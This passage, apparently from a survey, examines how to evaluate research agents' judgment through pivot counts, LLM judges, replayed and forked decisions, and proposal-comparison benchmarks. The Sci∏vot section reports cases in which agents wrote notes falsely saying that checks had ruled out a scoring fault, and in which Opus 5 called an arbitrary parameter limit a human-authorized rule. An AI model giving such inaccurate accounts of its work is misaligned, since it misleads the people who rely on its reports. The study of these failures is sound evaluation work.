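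The correlations also pool all 18 tasks, though every agent averaged at least 0.79 on one task and none averaged above 0.014 on another. A correlation may therefore partly reflect which tasks agents wander on, rather than whether wandering helps. The disagreement with Audran-Reiss and colleagues may be smaller than it looks, because planning five different architectures at the start differs from writing varied code over 100 steps.

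An agent may explore widely because a question is hard. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) compares five independent runs on each question in several web-search benchmarks. Searches tended to vary more between runs on BrowseComp, where about 78% of the failed runs went wrong in choosing a search direction. A question with few clues can lead agents both to try more varied searches and to fail.

### Pivots and returns

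Yan and colleagues looked at what agents do after their initial ideas. They labeled a change as a pivot if it altered the underlying pretrained model, the data representation, the training objective or the validation method. Across seven competitions, people pivoted in 25% of the transitions between versions. Codex pivoted in 9%, and MLEvolve, an agent that maintains several candidate solutions at once, pivoted in 58%. Both agents used GPT-5.4 mini and had twelve hours, so the sixfold difference between them comes from the scaffold.

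Codex's rate also depends on how one averages its ten runs. The appendix gives 2.8% by pooling all 1,695 transitions, but weighting each run equally gives about 13%. Most of the difference comes from two very short runs, with nine pivots in fifteen transitions. The exact figure therefore means little, but Codex seems to change direction less often than people, since it pivoted in fewer than 5% of transitions in each of its six longest runs.

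More pivoting did not bring better results. The researchers scored each of the three versions after a pivot as +1 if it improved the result and −1 if it worsened it. People averaged +0.089 and MLEvolve −0.008, so MLEvolve's gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Codex rarely pivoted, but when it did, it gained about as much as people did.

People also went back to approaches they had set aside. A version counted as a return if it shared at least 60% of its features with an earlier version, resembled that version clearly more than its immediate predecessor, and came after something dissimilar. The stronger competitors returned in 9% of eligible versions, and 78% of those returns ended above the version they went back to. At the 9% rate, Codex would have returned about 60 times, but it did so once. MLEvolve never returned, though this may reflect the format of the data more than the agent's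 behavior. The researchers split its search tree into separate paths, so going back to an early solution would start a new path instead of counting as a return within the old one.

The human competitors are an imperfect comparison because they worked for weeks and could see one another's public code, so Yan and colleagues treat them as a reference group rather than a control. The agents' habits were also easy to change. A prompt of about a thousand tokens, based on what people did, reduced Codex's repetitive adjustment of the weights of models it had already combined roughly fivefold, and scores rose in five of the seven competitions. But the prompt also banned a simple validation method, and Codex stopped using it completely, although top competitors still had it in about a quarter of their versions. An agent's counts can therefore move closer to human ones because it follows a written rule,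 even if it hasn't learned when the rule applies.

Studies of web-search agents detect pivots without labels. *ACM* (2026) counts a pivot whenever the similarity between searches falls below a threshold, and tracks the fraction of steps so far that were pivots. It reports results for several thresholds because any single cutoff is arbitrary. Very high similarity can indicate repetition. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) measures how much consecutive searches overlap in meaning, words and retrieved documents, and describes an agent that kept rewording essentially the same query.

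Backtracking is easier to interpret when the evaluator knows the answer. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) tracks how far an agent's code is from known solutions to a programming task. Any step that increases the distance counts as backtracking, and "uphill mass" is the share of all movement that is away from the solutions. Open-ended research has no known solution to measure this distance from.

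### The expected value of an experiment

None of these counts shows whether an experiment was worth running. One way to put a value on it is the expected information gain, which is the expected fall in uncertainty about the hypotheses:

Expected information gain = entropy before the experiment − average entropy after it

The entropy formula is the same as before, but p is now the probability of each hypothesis. The average weights each possible result by its probability.

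Suppose the agent thinks worked solutions are as likely to help as not, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. A test that gives the right answer 90% of the time, whichever hypothesis is true, would leave one hypothesis at 90% and the other at 10%. That is 0.47 bits of uncertainty, a reduction of about 0.53 bits. A quick experiment on a tiny dataset might be right only 60% of the time, which would reduce uncertainty by about 0.03 bits. It can therefore be the worse choice even if it uses a tenth of the resources.

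An agent also learns little from an experiment whose result it can predict. If it is 99% certain beforehand that a pass-or-fail test will pass, the result has an entropy of about 0.08 bits. This entropy is an upper limit on how much the agent can expect to learn about its hypotheses from the test.

To apply this to a log, an evaluator needs the probability of each hypothesis before the experiment and the probability of each result if that hypothesis is true. Agents rarely record these probabilities. They typically write that an idea is promising, or that a result would be surprising, without giving a number. They may not list the rival hypotheses, and may think of the right one only after seeing the data. Kanke's agents did set a passing threshold for each experiment in advance, but a threshold does not show how likely the agent thought a pass was.

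The evaluator could ask the agent for probabilities after the run, but the answers might reflect hindsight. Asking before every experiment might change how the agent works, and its probabilities might still be poorly calibrated. If the evaluator supplies her own probabilities, she is relying on expert grading again. Even accurate probabilities would not show whether the hypotheses mattered, since a bit of information about a trivial question counts as much as a bit about an important one.

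### When to leave a direction

For the same reason, an early pivot is neither good nor bad in itself. Suppose an agent gives a direction a 50% chance of working and abandons it at hour 5, after a negative test. If the test detects a real effect 95% of the time and gives false alarms 5% of the time, the negative result lowers the chance that the direction works to 5%, and the agent was right to leave. If the test has the same false-alarm rate but detects a real effect only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to 42%. In that case the agent has learned very little, and leaving was probably a mistake unless it had a better option.

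The time to pivot is five hours in both logs, much as the quick rejections in the shadow evaluations looked alike in the logs. A late pivot is just as ambiguous, because the agent may have been stubborn or may have needed the time to run a proper test.

Zou and colleagues found some evidence that the best time to switch depends on the task. One of their agents, Autoresearch, keeps a change if it improves the validation score and undoes it otherwise. Autoresearch ranked first on tasks where small changes often helped, but sixth on tasks where they seldom did. The researchers then built an agent that starts the same way but explores several branches once progress stalls. Its average improvement was 0.208, against 0.192 for Autoresearch and 0.193 for the best of the other agents. That margin is small for three runs per task, and the researchers grouped the tasks only after seeing the results.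 Still, scoring agents against a fixed number or timing of pivots would have rewarded the wrong behavior on some of these tasks.

An evaluator could determine whether an agent abandoned an approach too early by building an environment with known dead ends. For ordinary research logs, someone has to judge whether the evidence at that point justified abandoning the approach.

### Language models as judges of logs

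Evaluators increasingly give that job to an LLM judge. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested how well such judges find faults whose locations the researchers already knew. The logs and reports came from agents that search the web to answer questions, rather than agents that train models. A language model edited only one step of a log, or one passage of a report, to introduce a specific fault, such as a repeated search or a citation that did not support a claim. Two people with graduate-level expertise checked each edit. The resulting benchmark, REFLECT, pairs each original with its edited version. It has 140 pairs with faults in reasoning, 132 with faults in tool use and 200 with faults in the final report.

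Fourteen models acted as judges and scored the original and the edited version separately. A judge was correct only if it gave the original a strictly higher score. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B did best on reasoning faults, at 45.7%. GPT-5.3-Codex did best on tool-use faults, at 54.5%, and on report faults, at 47.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 found 53.0% of the tool-use faults but only 19.3% of the reasoning faults.

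Equal scores count as misses, so these figures do not mean that the judges did worse than chance. Qwen3-32B scored 0% on reasoning faults, presumably because it gave most pairs equal scores rather than scoring the faulty logs higher. But a judge that can't detect a planted fault is little use for grading research judgment. None of the judges came from the GPT-6 generation, and newer models may do better.

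The judges did better when they saw the log up to a certain point and rated only the next step. GPT-5.4's accuracy on reasoning faults rose from 37.1% to 55.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.1% to 55.4%. The researchers attribute this to a single fault having little effect on the overall score for a long log, but being plainly visible when the judge looks at the faulty step. GPT-5.4 did about as well on single steps when the grade wasn't divided into separate criteria (56.4%), so the criteria don't explain the improvement.

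An evaluator would probably see smaller gains than these in practice. The benchmark directed the judge to the edited step, but nobody knows in advance where a real agent went wrong. An evaluator would have to grade every step, and the accuracy figures do not measure how many sound steps the judge would mark down.

Judging single steps also worked less well for some faults that depend on context. One was shallow reflection, where an agent summarizes its results without noticing what is missing or adjusting its next search. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized this fault better when they judged the whole log. Shallow reflection is also the planted fault closest to poor research judgment, so an evaluator who judges only single steps may miss the fault she most wants to find.

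Language models seem more dependable at describing a step than at inferring its purpose. Yan and colleagues had two models label the same versions and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.80 when the models labeled which parts of the machine-learning process a version contained, but 0.61 when they labeled the purpose of a change. Human reviewers checked 100 of the purpose labels and agreed with 81%. Counts of what an agent changed therefore have a firmer basis than counts that depend on its reasons.

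## Replaying decisions from real research projects

Whether an agent was right to abandon a direction depends on what it knew at the time, which a count of pivots leaves out. Replaying the decision tests it directly. An evaluator cuts off the record of a real project at a decision point and asks a model for the next step. The model sees only the code, results and notes that existed at that moment.

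Suppose a person ran the arithmetic project and her code had the same bug, which truncated the training examples. On the third day she got 41% from worked solutions instead of about 55%, so she gave up on them and spent two days on bare equations before a colleague found the bug. An evaluator could show a model the record up to the 41% result and ask what to do next. A model that suggests looking at the training examples would get credit for choosing better than she did, without having to write the fix.

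The evaluator also needs something to compare the suggestion with. The record shows what the researcher did, but she may have been wrong, so the evaluator usually has to infer from the rest of the project what she should have done. If the model writes its own next step, somebody has to judge it. Software can score the answer if the model instead chooses between two written plans, but then the model no longer has to think of the good option itself.

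### Forking a run

In a replay, nobody carries out the model's suggestion. With forking, the evaluator restores an agent's run to an earlier state, has the agent take a different step, and lets each version continue to the end. In the arithmetic project, one branch would inspect the data, another would move on to equations, and the evaluator would compare their final scores.

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) defines a step's effect as a contrast with the actual run. It recommends replacing the step with a new action drawn from the same agent, rather than deleting it, because deletion puts the agent in a situation it would not normally meet. It also notes that a step can have almost no direct effect but a large total effect, by changing the agent's later choices. For example, reading a paper on Monday might not change any result that day but still determine which model the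 agent trains on Friday. A judge who looks only at Monday's step could easily miss the later effect.

Published examples of forking come from shorter tasks. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes a coding agent that had to fix a numerical bug. In the original run, the agent read the test file at its third turn, recognized the relevant constant and eventually passed the tests. In the fork, it opened the documentation instead, never found the right value and failed. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) compares three decisions at each fork of a tool-using agent's run, starting each from the same restored state. Both papers use the comparisons to train agents rather than to grade them. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) changes what a search agent sees instead of what it does, by removing one document from a list of ten search results and replaying the run from there.

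Comparable experiments on long research projects are hard to find, probably because they require so much compute. If the arithmetic agent forks after 10 of its 40 GPU hours, each branch can use up to 30 more. Comparing three next steps with five continuations each would take up to 450 GPU hours for a single decision, whereas a replay takes a few model calls.

The repeats are necessary because later steps involve chance. Suppose one step leads to success 60% of the time and another 40%. A single continuation of each would rank them correctly 36% of the time, rank them wrongly 16% of the time, and produce a tie 48% of the time. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* warns that a single pair of continuations does not establish what an action caused. *Davinci-Tool* removes the model's randomness after the fork, but this shows only one possible future for each decision.

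Forking also makes the score depend on implementation skill again. The score measures how much the decision helped that agent, which may be much less than it would have helped a better programmer.

### Anthropic's test on researchers' detours

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports a replay test on the company's own work sessions from between January and March 2026. In each session, a researcher was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher pursued a direction that took the session off course before it recovered.

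Various Claude models received only the work from before the detour and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, given the outcome of the session, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researchers' choice 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

Anthropic's chart shows win rates for nine models, going back to Claude 3 Haiku, with Opus 4.6 at about 55% and Opus 4.7 at about 59%. It also shows a practical ceiling, based on answers from a model that had seen the whole session. With 129 moments, each win rate has a margin of error of about eight points, so the difference between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview is better established than the smaller differences between neighboring models.

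### Why 50% is not parity

Anthropic chose the moments because the researcher had gone wrong, rather than at random, and it says that the test is not a like-for-like comparison. A win rate of 50% therefore does not support the conclusion in *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, a blog post about these results, that a human researcher's taste is no longer better than the model's.

Suppose two equally good researchers each choose badly at one decision in five, independently of each other. If an evaluator gives the second researcher only the decisions that the first got wrong, she will choose well in 80% of them and equally badly in the other 20%. If the judge splits ties evenly, she wins 90% of the comparisons, although she is no better than the first researcher. Bad choices probably happen at difficult moments, so it is more realistic to assume that she would go wrong at half of these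 decisions, in which case she would still win 75%. Even someone who made an equally bad suggestion every time would win 50%.

Real suggestions are not simply good or bad, so we cannot calculate how good Opus 4.5's judgment was from its 51% win rate. But an agent whose judgment equaled the researchers' should have won clearly more than half the time on moments like these.

Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments at which the researcher's next move was already strong. There the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The two results together give a rough idea of how a model might do on ordinary work. If one decision in ten were a detour and the other nine were strong, a model with win rates of 64% and 20% would win about 24% overall:

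0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20% = 24.4%

The model would reach 50% only if about 68% of the researchers' decisions were detours. This is only an illustration, because the 20% figure is not for Mythos Preview alone and many decisions are neither detours nor strong moves. Selecting decisions where the researchers made strong moves also biases the comparison in their favor, so 20% probably understates the models' judgment, just as 64% overstates it.

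The selection is less of a problem for comparisons between models, because they are all tested on the same 129 moments. Anthropic uses the human choice mainly as a fixed baseline for comparing models over time.

### A judge that knows the ending

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge a past decision by how it turned out, as if the outcome had been predictable. Suppose the evidence on the third day of a project gives a 70% chance that a data bug caused a problem and a 30% chance that a badly chosen learning rate did. If both are equally quick to check, the researcher should check the data first. But if the learning rate turns out to be the cause, a judge that knows the outcome may prefer a model that guessed the learning rate was at fault.

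Hindsight can also affect which moments the evaluator selects. In this example, checking the data would look like a detour because the session made progress only after the researcher moved on. Some of Anthropic's 129 detours may therefore have been sound decisions that turned out badly. Over many cases, luck should roughly even out when models are compared with each other, but it won't when they are compared with the researchers, because the evaluator is more likely to select moments when the researchers were unlucky.

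A judge that can't see how the project ended might not know which step would have helped, so an evaluator could use two judges. One would see only what the model saw and rate whether the step was reasonable. The other would see the full record and rate whether the step would have worked. If the first judge rates a step low and the second rates it high, the model was probably lucky.

The judge in Anthropic's test also came from the same family as the models it judged. Models with similar training may favor the same kinds of next step or the same way of describing one, and a carefully written suggestion may look better than a researcher's brief instruction. Anthropic ran the test on strong moments to check the judge for bias, and the 20% result rules out a judge that nearly always prefers Claude's suggestions.

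This check could miss a smaller bias. Suppose the judge wrongly gives Claude one in ten of the comparisons it should lose. A true win rate of 55% on the detours would then appear as 59.5%, and a true rate of 11% on the strong moments would appear as about 20%. Nobody could detect the error from the 20% alone. A better test would be to have human researchers and another company's model judge a sample of the same comparisons.

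### Corrections to agents' plans

Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Sci∏vot*, built a benchmark from the opposite kind of mistake. For about six months, senior researchers supervised agents on 26 computational projects and stepped in when an agent's judgment seemed wrong. The benchmark contains 248 of these interventions:

| Field | Projects | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Applied mathematics and scientific computing | 8 | 85 |
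| AI and machine learning | 9 | 59 |
| Robotics and control | 4 | 58 |
| Biological imaging | 1 | 21 |
| Mechanics and materials | 2 | 20 |
| Earth sciences | 2 | 5 |

In each case, a model reads the project's files as they stood before the intervention and chooses between the agent's original plan and a corrected one, which counts as the right answer. Each model answers twice, with the plans in opposite orders, because some models strongly prefer one position. Its score is the average of the two answers. Without the project files, Claude Opus 5 chose the corrected plan 44% of the time when that plan came first and 74% when it came second.

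For comparison, thirteen doctoral students and postdocs who had not worked on the projects answered the same questions. They could ask an AI assistant to explain the files, but they made the choices themselves.

| | With project files | Plans only | Best score with files at any setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.5% | 63.7% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.9% | 58.9% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.1% | 46.8% | 37.7% |
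| Grok 4.6 | 33.1% | 54.0% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.2% | 55.8% | 52.0% |
| Human researchers | 73.4% | – | – |

The first two columns use medium reasoning effort. Guessing would score 50%. Four of the five models scored below that when they could read the project files, which means they chose the agent's mistaken plan more than half the time. All five scored higher without the files, although for Astra the difference may be due to chance.

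The models' preference for the original plan is more likely to come from the files than from the plan's wording, because the files include the agent's explanations of its results, some of which were wrong. Sun and colleagues attribute the preference partly to wording, since a language model wrote the original plan and the corrected plan reads less like a model's own text. But the wording was the same in both conditions, and four of the five models favored the corrected plan when they saw only the two plans.

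In one project, a small language model scored zero on 480 coding problems because the scoring code never extracted the answers from its output. The agent had written in its notes that earlier checks ruled out a scoring fault, so it planned to repeat the test with a larger model. In one of its responses, Opus 5 accepted the note and argued that the problem was the model's size. In another project, an agent had set four of a cloth simulation's six parameters to zero in every run, until the choice looked like a rule. Opus 5 described it as a restriction that a human had authorized. Someone reading the logs of a finished project would want to catch this kind of mistake, but the models seem to have adopted it from the logs.

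The models often started too large in one case and too small in another, so a rule such as "start small" would not fix their choices. In the first case, the correction was to try 20 items per condition before running 200, but the models kept the larger run in seven of ten responses. In the second, three short training runs could not answer the question, and the correction was a single run of the full 8,000 steps. The models kept the short runs in six of ten responses.

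Every case comes from a plan that a senior researcher rejected, so these scores do not mean that models are worse than a coin toss at research decisions in general. If 95% of an agent's plans were sound, a model that approved all of them would be right 95% of the time in ordinary use but would score zero on this benchmark. Anthropic's test has the opposite bias, because it selects moments when people went wrong.

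Sun and colleagues also used the same five models to filter the cases. They ran each model on each case under twelve conditions and, with four exceptions, kept only cases in which a minimum share of the responses favored each plan. This removed cases on which the models nearly always agreed, whether right or wrong, so it could have raised or lowered their average score. The filter did not use the human answers, so it may account for part of the gap between people and models. Sun and colleagues describe the scores as diagnostic, not as estimates of how often models make good research decisions.

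### More effort and second thoughts

Letting the models reason for longer helped at most a little. Between the lowest and highest effort settings, Astra's score rose from 57.7% to 63.1% and Opus 5's from 40.5% to 46.8%, while Sol's fell from 36.1% to 29.2%. The amount of computation at each setting differs between companies, so these changes do not show which model benefits most from the same amount of extra reasoning.

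Sun and colleagues also asked each model to reconsider its medium-effort answers twice, without saying whether they were right. Average accuracy rose from 39.2% to 44.0% after the first review, then fell to 42.3% after the second. In the first review, the models corrected 422 wrong answers and abandoned 302 right ones.

The models had many more wrong answers than right ones to change, which could explain what looks like a modest improvement in judgment. Across the five models, about 1,508 of the 2,480 initial answers were wrong and 972 were right. In the first review, the models changed 28% of their wrong answers and 31% of their right ones. In the second, they changed 19% and 28%. Terra rose from 29.2% to 52.0% after one review, which is about what random answers would score.

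Opus 5 changed its plan for the faulty scoring code twice. In its first review, it questioned the agent's note and chose the corrected plan, partly for a mistaken reason. In its second, it noticed that mistake. It then claimed, contrary to the code, that the coding problems had gone through the same scoring steps as another set that had worked, and it went back to the wrong plan.

### Whether the correction was right

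A senior researcher's correction does not prove that the corrected plan was better. The project followed the new plan, so the record does not show what the original plan would have produced. A project may also have succeeded because of a later decision.

The evidence for a correction is strongest when it exposes a plain error. In the coding example, an audit found a fault in the scoring code, and regrading the same outputs recovered 70 correct answers out of 480. Repeating the test with a larger model would not have fixed the fault. The cloth example depends more on scientific argument. The best results sat at the edge of the permitted range, which is a good reason to question that range, but Sun and colleagues accept that the concerns Opus 5 raised about the cost and stability of a wider search were relevant.

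The corrected plans also reflect hindsight, because Grok 4.6 wrote them from both the intervention and the project's later findings. In the coding example, the senior researcher had asked the agent to keep the small model and find suitable tasks. The corrected plan also includes fixing the scoring fault, which a later audit found. The benchmark's right answer is therefore better informed than the researcher's advice was at the time. The instructions for writing cases also excluded corrections that could not be linked to an error, so a researcher's mistaken interventions were less likely to be included.

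Grok 4.6 was also one of the models tested. In a small pilot with three writers and thirteen comparable cases, it did not score highest on the cases it had written. But the writer did affect the difficulty. Given only the plans, Astra scored 53.8% on its own cases and 76.9% on Opus 5's.

The human results give the corrections some independent support. The thirteen researchers had no stake in the projects and could not see the later history. They chose the corrected plan in 182 cases and the agent's plan in the other 66. In those 66 cases, they may have missed something in an unfamiliar field, the senior researcher may have known something that wasn't in the files, or the agent's plan may have been as good. Running both plans from the saved state for a sample of the projects would help settle the question, although some projects lasted months.

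### Comparing models with what researchers did next

An evaluator can avoid looking for mistakes by using the researchers' actual next step as the reference. In *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, Kanke, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) have a model propose what to do next in a project and compare its answer with what the original researchers chose. This reference is available for ordinary decisions as well as dramatic ones, and it does not require anyone to decide afterwards who was right.

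This method may penalize a step that is just as good as the one the researchers took. If a project has three equally good next steps and the researchers took one of them, a perfect adviser who picks among the three at random will match them only a third of the time. A model could also match them by learning their habits, including the bad ones. Departing from human choices is still some evidence of poor judgment, because unmatched proposals did so badly in the expert review by Zhong and colleagues. They also concluded that agents' main limitation is deciding how to pursue a direction rather than knowing what to work on, and replayed decisions are well suited to testing this.

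A LessWrong post, *can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, applies a similar idea to published papers. The researchers took four AI safety papers, hid everything except the main finding, and asked seven models to propose the missing experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each proposal matched a hidden experiment. A proposal counted as a match if it varied the same thing as the hidden experiment, even if the model had not predicted the result.

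The results depended more on the paper than on the model. With 64 proposals each, the models together found all eight hidden experiments in one paper but only two of seven in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched or beat the stronger Claude Fable 5 on all four papers. The researchers acknowledge that a paper follows only one of many sound paths, so a low score may mean that the authors did something unusual. A budget of 64 proposals also rewards breadth, so the score does not test whether a model could choose among its ideas, as a researcher with time for only three experiments must.

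Another problem with published papers is that a model may have memorized the answers. The post originally flagged Claude Haiku 4.5 as having memorized a paper published after the model's release. A commenter pointed out the error, and the researchers conceded that they had relied on asking models whether they recognized a paper. The commenter and the researchers now doubt that memorization affected the results, but models' answers are a poor test of it. Private project records avoid the problem only until they are released. Sun and colleagues have released their questions with the answers, so later models may have been trained on them.

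Papers also leave out most abandoned attempts, so a test built from them can cover which control experiment should come next but not whether the researchers should have given up a month earlier.

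## Choosing between two research proposals

Sci∏vot asked models to choose between two plans for a project already under way. An evaluator can use the same format before any work begins by showing a model two research proposals and asking which is better. This is a forced choice, because the model can't call the proposals equal or reject both. Its score is the percentage of pairs on which its answer matches a label recording which proposal experts preferred or which one later did better.

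Comparing two proposals is easier than rating each one because people use rating scales differently. Suppose one researcher gives the worked-solutions proposal 4 out of 5 and the short-sums proposal 3, while a harsher colleague gives them 2 and 1. Their ratings differ by two points on each proposal, but they agree about which is better. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* that comparing two ideas is easier because there is no universal standard for scoring a single idea. However, a choice between two proposals does not show whether either is worth pursuing.

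Guessing scores 50% on a forced-choice test between two proposals, as in Sci∏vot. Some tests instead show each pair in both orders and give credit only if the model is right both times. Guessing then scores 25%, and a model that always picks the first proposal scores zero. Tong and colleagues use this rule, and one of their small models scored 5.3% before training. Evaluators can't compare percentages from two forced-choice tests without checking how each one handles order.

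### Building TASTE

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used expert preferences as the labels. They started with 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to the Anthropic Fellows Program, which runs four-month projects in empirical AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 then generated questions that might have prompted each proposal. One question was what research would help when defenses against malicious instructions do well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks. The team's final set had 45 questions, including some the team wrote itself.

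Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 new proposals for each question. Automated filters and an agent working with human feedback reduced these to three per question, or 135 in all. One filter favored proposals that resembled the human ones. Baig and colleagues thought this filter improved the proposals but made them less novel, so the benchmark is a poor test of whether a model can recognize a highly original idea.

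Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals. Four of them read the three proposals for each question and gave each proposal an overall score from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time alignment researcher). They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

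To find out whether the scores reflected more than one person's opinion, the team compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not taken part in the same discussion:

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

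Agreement therefore rose from 53% to 68% only with both discussion and strong confidence. Discussion did not raise agreement overall, and strong confidence before discussion raised it only to 59%. The 68% comes from about 60 comparisons, so its exact value is uncertain. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57%, which suggests that discussion did more than pool their opinions.

The team recorded the discussions and had Claude Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by cause. In 17% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work. A short conversation can fix both problems. But in 23%, the researchers expected a technique or a future AI system to behave differently, and in 21%, they gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty.

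For the final benchmark, the team kept pairs in which one researcher had strong confidence about both proposals after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. The team then limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

In 74 of these pairs, the two proposals answer different questions, so the researcher scored them separately and never compared them directly. The label is the proposal that the researcher scored higher. One of the ten researchers supplied 38 of the 92 labels, and four supplied none. TASTE therefore depends heavily on one person's preferences, although other researchers often shared them.

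### What 77% agreement means

Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the labels 77% of the time. For many pairs, nobody in the other discussion group had scored both proposals, so the team drew a score for each proposal separately, often from different people, and treated the higher-scoring proposal as the preferred one. This method probably understates agreement, because a proposal can lose just because its scorer was harsher. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

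Other choices may have raised the estimate. The team used the same ratings to check that its filters increased agreement and to estimate agreement on the pairs that passed them. It also left out seven pairs with tied scores or no usable comparison. Counting those as half right would lower the estimate to about 75%. Randomly choosing which pairs to drop to meet the ten-appearance limit gave estimates from 70% to 82%.

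Agreement of 77% does not mean that each expert is right 77% of the time. Suppose there is a correct order for every pair, and each researcher finds it with probability q, independently of the others. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

Agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 77% then implies that each researcher is right about 87% of the time. The 53% agreement before discussion would imply 62%, so researchers who often disagree can still have a fair amount of judgment. On the same assumptions, a model that matches 60% of the labels is right about 64% of the time. But researchers who read the same papers may share the same mistakes, which would make them agree more often than their accuracy alone would predict. The formula also assumes that a correct order exists, which is doubtful when researchers disagree about what matters.

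### Models on TASTE

The team tested 19 models at their highest completed reasoning effort, averaging each model's answers over both orders of the proposals and over prompts with and without the original question. Fable 5 did best, at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. Gemini 3.1 Pro came last, at 41%. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the ranking is unreliable. Only Fable 5 scored above chance, and only narrowly. The tests predate the release of GPT-6 Astra.

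Fable 5 also improved with effort, from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest. It improved similarly, from 46% to 58%, when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved with effort in both formats.

The models did especially badly on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question:

| | All 92 pairs | Different questions, questions shown | Same question, question shown | Same question, question hidden |
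|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 60% | 69% | 31% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 66% | 33% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55% | 59% | 33% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 52% | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 49% | 28% | 50% |
| Other researchers | 77% | 76% | 82% | – |

When the models could see the question, they tended to prefer the proposal that answered it more directly, even though they were instructed to judge the proposal's own merits. Hiding the question raised these five models' scores by an average of 17 points, but they still did no better than chance, so this preference explains only part of their failure. Outside the benchmark, a model with the same preference may reject a proposal that addresses a better question than the one its user had in mind.

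The models also weighted importance and novelty differently from the researchers. Their ratings of which proposal was more important closely matched their own choices but were only weakly related to the researchers' choices. Their novelty ratings showed the opposite pattern. Opus 4.8's ratings of which proposal was more novel had a correlation of 0.51 with the researchers' preferences but −0.04 with its own. These ratings evidently reflected something that mattered to the researchers but had no weight in the model's choices.

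The wording of the prompt also affected the scores. In the main test, the prompt asked each model to predict how a particular researcher had judged the proposals. When it asked for the model's own judgment instead, Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62% and Fable 5's stayed at 60%. The main result therefore measures how well a model predicts a colleague's opinion, which is a different skill from forming a sound opinion of its own.

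### Easy pairs and hurried raters

The filters removed most of the hard choices. For proposals that answered the same question, the researchers' initial scores gave 328 comparisons with researchers in the other pair. Only 18 remained after the team required discussion, strong confidence and a two-point gap. A model that reached 77% on TASTE would show that it can spot differences that seem large to an expert, but it might still not help a laboratory choose between two good proposals on its shortlist.

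A benchmark can't restore the harder pairs because the researchers' agreement on them was close to chance, which leaves no reliable label to score against. The remaining pairs were not easy for the models either. The filters also did not require other researchers to agree with the label, and on 16 pairs most of them preferred the other proposal. Fable 5 matched the label on 56% of those pairs and on 64% of the 63 pairs where most of the other researchers agreed with it. A model that shared the other researchers' preferences should have scored well below 50% on the disputed pairs, but 16 pairs are too few to determine whether Fable 5 shares them.

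Four proposals appear ten times each, and they account for much of the gap between people and models. On the 52 pairs without them, the researchers' estimated agreement falls to about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%, so the gap between them shrinks from 17 points to 8.

After publication, one reader complained that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, about ten minutes per proposal in total. The reader also pointed out that Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. Someone deciding whether to spend four months on a project would look up the related work.

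A separate exercise by Baig and colleagues supports the complaint about the researchers. Researchers compared human proposals with proposals from the scaffold, without a discussion stage. Human and scaffold proposals each won about half the time, but the researchers agreed with one another only about half the time. Baig and colleagues concluded that the researchers would have needed more time and a discussion to give useful judgments.

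Another reader objected that the researchers could discuss their scores and the models could not. The authors replied that a good reasoning model should be able to use extra thinking time more efficiently than a script that imitates a discussion, and that Fable 5 did improve with more effort. They also accepted that it would be more precise to say models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked for less than an hour. The distinction matters because the researchers' agreement rose from 59% before discussion to 79% afterwards on pairs of proposals from different questions that passed the confidence and score filters. Nobody seems to have tested whether a discussion between models would produce a similar gain, though the experiment would take few resources.

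### Citations as the label

Labels can also come from later events, such as the 2026 papers that Zhong and colleagues compared with agents' proposals. *Proof of Time* (2026) calls such tests semi-verifiable, because anyone can check the event but it is an imperfect proxy for the quality of an idea.

Citations are the most common choice of event. TastyBench, an early research project from 2025 that is unrelated to TASTE, ranks papers by citation velocity, measured as average monthly citations over the first 15 months. It started with 200 papers on reinforcement learning for language models, each published in early 2024 and cited at least 20 times, and kept the 38 that proposed new algorithms for mathematics, coding and reasoning.

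A language model then reduced each abstract to a paragraph about the approach, leaving out the results. Other models compared these paragraphs in pairs, and each model's choices were converted into a ranking with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. A model's score was the correlation between its ranking and the one based on citations.

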